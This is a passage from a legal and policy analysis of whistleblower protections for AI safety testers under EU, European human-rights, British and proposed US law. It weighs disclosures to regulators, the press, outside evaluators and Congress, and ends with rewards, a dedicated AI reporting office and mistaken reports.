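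In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI but left Article 87 unchanged. The amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, companies cannot breach those requirements, so staff have fewer breaches to report.

The rules for general-purpose models, the kind the tester works on, are already in force, and the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing them on 2 August (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents and loss of control.

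The AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025, as the Law Society of Ireland describes in *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. People with a professional connection to a developer can submit documents anonymously in any EU language and answer questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. eucrim reports that the office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. Under the directive, a report to a relevant EU body receives the same protection as one to a national authority.

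The July amendments also let the office enter premises, copy records and question staff when it investigates AI systems that a company has built on its own model. In such an investigation, the tester may not need to send a copy of the prompt file.

A tester still working in San Francisco could also use this channel, but their main protection would be anonymity. European employment law would probably not stop an American company from firing someone in California, and the DTSA's immunity does not cover reports to foreign officials.

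### Does the AI Act apply before release?

The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or an AI system into service, so it may not cover the tester's model. But companies often use a new model internally before they sell it, for example to write code, and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such use.

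The argument for coverage relies on Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which treats a model as being on the market once the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that this can include a system only the company's staff use. But the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. That exemption probably covers a model that summarises meetings, but might not cover one that helps build the company's next product.

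If the tester's model exists only in a test environment, the Act probably does not cover it yet. The tester could still report a potential breach if the company is very likely to release the model in Europe without dealing with the risk.

Uncertainty about the directive's scope may help the tester. The directive requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is within its scope, and it is hard to call that belief unreasonable when specialists consider the question open. A tester who has read the argument for coverage, or taken a lawyer's advice, would be better able to show reasonable grounds.

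### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and also binds the United Kingdom, can protect disclosures that the directive does not. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, and the European Court of Human Rights can rule that a country violated it by convicting a whistleblower or letting an employer dismiss one.

In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office gave a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case. He lost his job, and the court found a violation of Article 10. Yurttaguel (2024) lists the six criteria it used:

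- which channel the person used for the disclosure
- the public interest in the information
- whether the information was authentic
- whether the person acted in good faith
- the damage to the employer
- how severe the punishment was

In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights later applied these criteria to a leak from a private company. Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accountancy firm PwC, which obtained favourable tax rulings for multinational companies. Another employee had copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents and given them to a journalist. After the media reported on some of these, Halet offered the same journalist more. In late 2012 he handed over 16 documents, 14 of them tax returns. Some appeared in a television programme in June 2013, and an association of journalists put all 16 online in 2014 as part of what became known as LuxLeaks.

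PwC dismissed Halet and reached a settlement with him that limited its claim for damages to a symbolic euro but let it register a €10 million mortgage against his assets. A Luxembourg court gave him a suspended nine-month prison sentence and a €1,000 fine. An appeal court kept only the fine. He first lost at the European Court of Human Rights, but in February 2023 its Grand Chamber of 17 judges ruled for him by twelve votes to five (Voorhoof, 2023).

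Halet had gone straight to a journalist, but the judges accepted this because the tax arrangements were legal and part of PwC's ordinary business, so an internal complaint would have achieved little. The documents were authentic, and nobody seriously disputed his good faith.

The Grand Chamber and the Luxembourg courts disagreed mainly about how to weigh the public interest against the damage. The Luxembourg courts had thought his documents added too little to what people already knew. The Grand Chamber found this too restrictive, because the documents made an essential contribution to an existing European debate. It also found that the Luxembourg courts had considered only the harm to PwC, so it also weighed the theft of data, the breach of professional secrecy and the harm to PwC's clients. It still concluded that the public interest outweighed all the damage, and that even a €1,000 fine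 was therefore disproportionate.

This result helps version B because it shows that a leak about lawful conduct can deserve protection. But the tester would find it harder than Halet did to justify going straight to the press. PwC was unlikely to abandon its business because an employee objected, whereas a manager or regulator might well delay a dangerous launch.

An employee also cannot know in advance how judges will weigh the judgment's criteria, because they have no fixed order of importance, and the court declined to define a whistleblower in general terms. Halet won more than ten years after his disclosure. Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) argues that the decision still falls short.

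### British whistleblower law

The United Kingdom left the EU before it had to implement the Whistleblower Directive. Its whistleblowing rules are in the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended in 1998. Under section 43B, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several problems, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to any individual's health or safety, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. The danger can be abroad, and there is no minimum number of victims.

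The danger must be past, present or "likely". In *Kraus v. Penna* (2004), a case about legal obligations, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. The company could argue that an unreleased model is not likely to endanger anyone. The tester could answer that the statute refers to people being endangered, not injured, and that even a small chance of a biological attack endangers them. Evidence that a launch was approaching or that the weights were badly protected would strengthen that answer.

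The worker must also disclose information, not just an opinion. "The model gives expert help with a biological weapon" probably has enough factual content, but "management is reckless" may not.

The conditions become stricter as the disclosure goes further from the employer:

| Section | Recipient | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 43C | The employer, or another person responsible for the problem | None |
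| 43D | A legal adviser | The worker is seeking legal advice |
| 43E | A government minister | A minister appointed the employer under legislation, which is unlikely at an AI company |
| 43F | A regulator on an official list | The worker reasonably believes that the matter is within the regulator's remit and that the information is substantially true |
| 43G | Anyone else, including a journalist | The worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true, does not act for personal gain, has a recognised reason for going outside, and acts reasonably |
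| 43H | Anyone, if the problem is exceptionally serious | As for 43G, but without the need for a recognised reason |

Under section 43G, a worker has a recognised reason if they have already told the employer or a listed regulator substantially the same thing, or reasonably expect retaliation for doing so. Fear that the employer will conceal or destroy evidence also counts, but only if no listed regulator covers the matter. In deciding whether the worker acted reasonably, a tribunal considers the recipient, the seriousness of the problem and how the employer or regulator responded to any earlier report.

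The official list is a weakness for AI staff because it does not appear to include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. A tester who writes to the institute may therefore have to meet the same conditions as one who calls a newspaper. The list does include the Health and Safety Executive, which covers risks to the public from work activities, and these might include developing a dangerous model. It also includes Members of Parliament, for matters that other listed bodies cover.

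Section 43J voids any part of an agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. This includes exit agreements, so a company in London could not use terms like OpenAI's old ones to prevent a former tester from making such a disclosure. The rest of the agreement stays in force.

Under British law, a dismissal for a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, regardless of how long the worker has been employed, and compensation has no upper limit. The worker can also apply within seven days of the dismissal for an order that keeps them on the payroll until the hearing.

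### Trade secrets and the British law of confidence

The 1996 Act does not give workers general immunity from trade-secret claims. The Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018, which implemented the EU directive while the United Kingdom was still a member, omit Article 5(b). They make a disclosure unlawful if it breaches confidence, so courts decide the question of public interest under older case law.

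British judges have long refused to protect confidences about wrongdoing, and in some later cases they have extended this principle to dangers and mistakes. In *Lion Laboratories v. Evans* (1984), two former technicians gave the *Daily Express* internal papers that cast doubt on the accuracy of a police breathalyser. The Court of Appeal allowed the newspaper to publish because inaccurate readings could lead to wrongful convictions, even though nobody had shown misconduct by the manufacturer. Of the cases discussed here, this is one of the closest to an AI safety leak, since the papers concerned a company's tests of its own product.

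The recipient still matters. In *W v. Egdell* (1990), a psychiatrist sent a confidential report to the authorities because he feared they would underestimate the danger posed by a patient who had killed five people. The Court of Appeal held that he was entitled to send it, but the judges indicated that he could not have sold it to a newspaper. A court could similarly allow the tester to give the prompt file to an official who might need it, but to publish only a one-sentence warning.

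### The tester tells a regulator, then a journalist

In version A, the company has publicly denied that its model has the capability. A tester in Dublin could report the denial to an authority as a suspected breach of EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading commercial practices. The Whistleblower Directive should then protect the tester's job and prevent a trade-secret suit, even over the prompt file, if the tester reasonably believed that the authority needed it. The result is similar in California, where a tester could combine SB 53 with the DTSA's immunity.

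If the tester calls a journalist the next day, neither American law covers the call. But in Dublin, the tester could keep both protections by showing that the breach posed an imminent or manifest danger, or by waiting until the authority had failed to act in time. In either case, the tester should give the journalist only the warning.

In London, the earlier report to a listed regulator would give the tester a recognised reason to disclose more widely, but a tribunal would ask why they did not wait for a reply. The tester could rely on section 43H, arguing that help with a biological weapon is exceptionally serious. If the company sued over the secret, the tester would cite *Lion Laboratories*.

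Version B is harder to protect under EU law because the tester has to identify an actual or likely breach. Member states may go further than the directive, and Ireland does. Its Protected Disclosures Act 2014 covers danger to anyone's health or safety and bars most civil claims over a protected disclosure. The Act excludes problems the worker is employed to detect, unless they involve an act or omission by the employer, but the tester could argue that training the model was such an act.

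A tester in Dublin could therefore send the prompt file in version B to an authority with some confidence that they would keep their job and avoid a trade-secret suit. For a tester in San Francisco, SB 53 would protect only the job. A tester in London would have a statutory claim if fired and could rely on *Egdell* if sued.

The colleague who maintains the test servers gains even more from the move. California law would not protect the colleague's job in version B, but Irish and British law would treat the colleague's warning much like the tester's.

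## Should the law protect more disclosures, and to whom?

In version B, where the company has apparently broken no law, California law would let it fire the colleague who maintains the test servers if the colleague warned the attorney general. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AI WPA), a 2025 bill in the US Congress, would protect the colleague's job. It would offer little protection against a trade-secret suit over the prompt file, and it covers only reports to managers and the government.

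### What the AI WPA covers

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. They do not have to work for an AI company, so a radiographer at a private clinic who reports a dangerous diagnostic model might qualify. The bill excludes common commercial products that merely contain AI, such as word processors.

A protected report must concern an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation can be any breach of federal law related to developing, deploying or using AI, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" when AI may create a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to public health or safety. The National Whistleblower Center considers the second part particularly significant because it covers conduct that is not already illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right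 On Its First Try*, point out that the danger does not have to reach SB 53's catastrophic threshold. An OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face could have reported it without predicting 50 deaths.

Under the bill, a security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. Leopold Aschenbrenner's OpenAI memo about foreign spies would fit this definition closely. But he sent it to board members, and the bill protects internal reports only if they go to a supervisor or to someone "working for the employer" who can act on them. A court would have to decide whether a director works for the company.

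Outside the company, the employee can tell the appropriate regulatory official, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. California's attorney general might count as a law enforcement agency, since the bill does not require the agency to be federal. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) for AIWI and the research group CARMA, recommends that the bill expressly name state attorneys general and cover violations of state AI laws, which it currently omits.

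The phrase about failing to respond in version B could leave a tester's first report unprotected. If the tester finds the danger on Monday morning and tells a manager that afternoon, the company has not yet failed to respond, so it could argue that the bill protects only a second report. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase for other reasons. They say employees would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. They somewhat overstate the burden, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief. The phrase has a purpose, since safety testers are supposed to find dangers and a company that is fixing one has done nothing wrong. But protecting the report anyway would only require such a company to refrain from punishing the person who made it.

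Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court and ask for a jury. The bill allows at least three years to sue, and up to ten in some cases, but it adopts the complaint procedure of an aviation whistleblower law, which has a 90-day filing deadline. An employee who relied on the longer limits could therefore miss the deadline for complaining to the department.

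An employee who wins would get their job back, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. The bill does not specify whether back pay includes shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median engineer's pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, double back pay would equal 86% to 112% of full pay for each year lost. It would not replace older unvested shares that had risen in value, which may be the larger loss.

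### Would it stop a trade-secret suit?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably not protect a former employee from a trade-secret lawsuit. The bill would forbid an employer to dismiss, threaten, harass or otherwise discriminate against someone in the terms of their "employment or post-employment". A former employee could argue that a lawsuit is harassment after employment, and the wording makes this easier to argue than under SB 53. But the bill does not mention trade secrets or grant immunity from suit, as Congress did in the Defend Trade Secrets Act.

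The bill also protects only a "lawful act". In version B, the company would argue that sending the prompt file to an official was misappropriation and therefore unlawful. On that reading, it could fire the tester as well as sue. The tester would reply that Congress cannot have meant to protect reports of dangers that break no law, but only if the reports contain no proof. The tester's reading seems better, but Congress could easily settle the point before passing the bill.

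The tester might also argue that the DTSA's immunity covers reporting a company's failure to respond to a danger, because the immunity applies to reports of a "suspected violation of law" and the AI WPA calls such a failure a "violation". This argument would probably fail because the bill only defines the term for its ban on retaliation. It does not make it illegal for a company to respond badly to a danger.

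The ban on waivers is more useful against an NDA. Gitau and colleagues read the ban as stopping a company from enforcing an NDA against a protected disclosure. They note that this helps only people who know their rights and speak up, so they would also ban agreements that could discourage a report, as the SEC's rule does for securities violations.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch 2026), a guide to best practice, recommends immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures. Congress could provide much of this by extending the DTSA's immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger. Ganz and Koch do not propose this extension in the analysis of the AI WPA they wrote with Gitau and Sayidali, although it would help the tester in version B more than most of the amendments they do propose there.

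### The bill in Congress

Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI WPA in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee, and 22 groups soon sent the chairman, Bill Cassidy, a letter supporting it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress was still working on in early December.

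Grassley also tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, according to Legal 500. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains that any senator can block such a request. The attempt evidently failed, since the bill was still pending on 5 November, but Legal 500 does not name an objector. Senator Rand Paul had blocked a different AI bill this way on 16 September, though that does not show that he opposed Grassley's. The bill Paul blocked, from John Kennedy, would have required developers to install an emergency "kill switch", according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

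If the AI WPA does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. Bernie Sanders is likely to take over the committee that has the bill, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

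Whistleblower rules could also pass as part of a larger package. Sayidali and colleagues note that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, includes whistleblower protections. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Employees could gain federal protection but lose the protections in SB 53. The draft's sponsors have since split it into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September.

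### Thirty whistleblowers

Whether the law should protect disclosures to people other than the AI WPA's recipients depends partly on how whistleblowers behave. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each, reading interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and what followed. They gave a range where the evidence was unclear.

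At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers had a moral motive, though at least ten also had a grudge and eight had a financial motive. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Only four sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it. Half made their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report outside it. At least 12 had doubted that anyone would act on their reports.

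These numbers may not represent whistleblowers in general because the lists contain famous people whose reports succeeded. Beri and Baker acknowledge that anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. Retaliation may also make a case more famous, so the true retaliation rate could be lower. Even without these biases, a sample of 30 cases would give the lower retaliation figure a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The sample also excludes people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, so it cannot show whether a better law would have persuaded them to speak.

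The finding that whistleblowers move towards outsiders is more reliable, because Beri and Baker cite an earlier study that also found this and did not have the same bias towards famous cases. A law that covers only official channels may therefore stop protecting some whistleblowers when they turn to outsiders, even if they tried those channels first.

### Government only, or the press as a last resort?

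The argument for protecting only disclosures to the government is that officials can act on a secret without spreading it. They can demand the prompt file, have experts test it and press the company to delay the launch. A newspaper can only publish the secret or withhold it, and its readers include people who want to build a weapon and rivals who want to copy the model.

But details reported to the government can still become public. The AI WPA protects a report to any member of Congress, and members cannot be sued or prosecuted for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used a subcommittee meeting to put much of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, on the public record. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected him. A bill meant to keep dangerous details confidential should perhaps send them to a committee with secure facilities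 and let other members receive the warning without the details.

The case for protecting disclosures to the press is that officials may do nothing. In version B, they may have no law to enforce, and they may be unable to tell whether the model's answers would work. Gitau and colleagues would protect a public disclosure when earlier reports have brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, when the person reasonably believes the danger is imminent and serious, or when the person reasonably believes official reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. They would not protect public disclosure of classified information.

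Fear of retaliation is too broad a condition. If more than half of whistleblowers suffer retaliation, most could reasonably claim to expect it and go straight to what was meant to be a last resort. The law could instead require that the person had no safe way to reach an official. That would rarely be true if the government offered a secure anonymous channel. The proposal also does not limit how much the person may reveal, whereas EU law generally protects people from liability only for disclosing what they reasonably thought necessary.

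Ganz and Koch's guide, also published in July 2026, recommends against protecting public disclosure because doing so would be unprecedented in the United States. The disagreement is odd because the two documents share two authors, and the guide overstates the novelty. Federal civil servants already have some protection when they talk to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, learned that the government was cancelling overnight missions from Las Vegas days after it had warned of a hijacking plot. He complained to his supervisor and an inspector general, then told a reporter. The government reversed the decision and later fired him. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that no statute had specifically prohibited his disclosure, so whistleblower law could protect it.

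Outside evaluators could be a compromise between officials and the press as recipients of disclosures, much as the open letter "A Right to Warn" suggested. An evaluator such as METR has the expertise to judge the tester's finding. But it can't stop a launch, and it depends on companies for access, so it may hesitate to anger them. A statute could address some of these problems by approving particular evaluators, setting security rules for them and requiring them to report serious dangers to the government.

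Evaluators may also need protection as whistleblowers. METR's staff do not work for Anthropic, so the AI WPA would not protect them if Anthropic ended their access after they reported the company. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a nonpublic system under a written agreement. But companies grant this access voluntarily, and one that could not safely end an agreement might never sign one. The rule would therefore work better if the law also required outside testing.

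### What a warning gives away

Much of this dispute would be easier to resolve if whistleblowers could reveal that a capability exists without revealing how to reproduce it. If a whistleblower says publicly that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, the public learns of the danger, but an attacker still needs the model and a way past its safeguards. A law could protect whistleblowers who tell a newspaper about the capability, but protect them for sharing the prompts that demonstrate it only if they share them with an official.

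Sometimes, however, the warning itself is dangerous. MacLean told the public that certain flights would have no marshals, which is information a hijacker could use. A warning can also help a rival, because research is less risky when someone else has shown that it works. Disclosing a warning is safer than disclosing the method only to the extent that the method is hard to rediscover, and AI can make rediscovery easier. If an employee says that a model broke a named encryption system, anyone with a similar model knows to try it on that system.

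Cryptography became a real test of this in December 2026. The US National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by Digg. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found. They announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping to develop new attacks.

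The companies likewise told everyone that weaknesses existed but kept the details from almost everyone. Without those details, people who rely on the affected systems cannot tell which ones to replace, and outside experts cannot check the companies' reassurance. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She opposed slowing the research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. On that view, secrecy can allow time for repairs but does not remove the danger.

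Security researchers have long handled ordinary software flaws in a similar way, telling the maker first and publishing after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. This works for encryption, which engineers can replace, though replacing it everywhere may take years. It works much less well for biological weapons, because there may never be a fix that makes the prompts safe to publish. A whistleblower law could therefore allow some technical details to be published eventually, but not others.

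The NSA also both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it might want a weakness repaired or might want to use it. The reports don't show that it intended to exploit these findings, but an employee might reasonably want another official to know about them.

Current proposals would not clearly protect an employee who thought the threat was immediate and told the NSA directly. The AI WPA refers to regulatory and law enforcement agencies, and the NSA is an intelligence agency. The DTSA's immunity covers reports to federal officials, but only reports of suspected violations of law, and a weak encryption system is not one. The employee would be safer telling a member of Congress under the AI WPA, but would still have to argue that the companies had failed to respond appropriately, even though they had told the government and restricted the findings.

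### Paying people to report

The AI WPA offers whistleblowers no rewards. Beri and Baker think an AI programme should offer them, and cite the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. They suggest a higher share for AI, where an employee may give up an unusually lucrative career.

Basing rewards on a percentage of the penalty works badly when penalties are small. The highest penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million. At the SEC's percentages, the reward would be $100,000 to $300,000, compared with the roughly $1.7 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk. In version B the tester would get nothing, because a company that has broken no law pays no penalty. Rewards could help expose fraud at AI companies, but rewards for reporting lawful dangers would need another source of money.

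The main objection to rewards is that they attract false reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to only 47 people. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm unless the government acts on them. That may be true of tips about fraud, but a tip about AI could contain weapon instructions or a company's designs, which the government would have to protect even if the tip were worthless. Rewards might also encourage people to copy more than they need. One remedy would be to pay nothing extra for documents that the government could have demanded from the company.

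Another worry is that money weakens people's moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the experimental evidence conflicts. Only four people in their sample used a legal process that could have paid them, so the cases provide little evidence of how a reward would change behaviour.

### A dedicated office

Beri and Baker also want one office to receive and investigate reports from the whole AI industry. It could advise people who are unsure whether what they have seen is serious enough to report. They warn against copying the SEC's staffing. Critics say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort tips, and at the 2024 volume each would have to handle between 500 and 830 tips a year.

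Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives reports about AI to have technical experts, acknowledge each report within a fixed time and tell the person who made it what the agency has done. A prompt answer could matter as much to the tester as legal protection, since someone who hears nothing may assume that nobody is acting and contact a journalist.

The most serious drawback is that the office would collect some of the most dangerous information from every laboratory, making it an obvious target for spies. It could reduce this risk by recording where the evidence is and inspecting it at the company, as the tester could ask the attorney general to do. The office would also need legal power to delay a release or order a repair. Otherwise, it could confirm that the tester was right in version B but be unable to act.

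### When the whistleblower is wrong

A safety tester rarely knows for certain that a model is dangerous. The model's answers may look expert but contain an error that only a laboratory test would reveal. The AI WPA therefore protects someone who "reasonably believes" they are reporting a violation or a vulnerability. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes this standard as good faith, but the bill is stricter, because a sincere belief can be unreasonable. Ganz and Koch would ask whether a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the same thing in the same circumstances. An experienced biologist might therefore have to check more carefully than a colleague who maintains the servers.

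A mistaken report could still delay a useful product, harm the reputations of wrongly accused colleagues or reveal a trade secret for nothing. But if the law protected only correct reports, the tester would have to be almost certain before speaking, and by then the company might have released the model.

How much error the law should tolerate depends on who receives the report. An official who receives a mistaken warning in confidence can check it and drop the matter, though this makes some work for the company. A newspaper that publishes the same mistake can print a correction, but the company may already have lost customers, and its secret will still be public. It would make sense to protect any reasonable mistake in a confidential report, but to expect someone who goes public to have checked the finding with another expert first, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.
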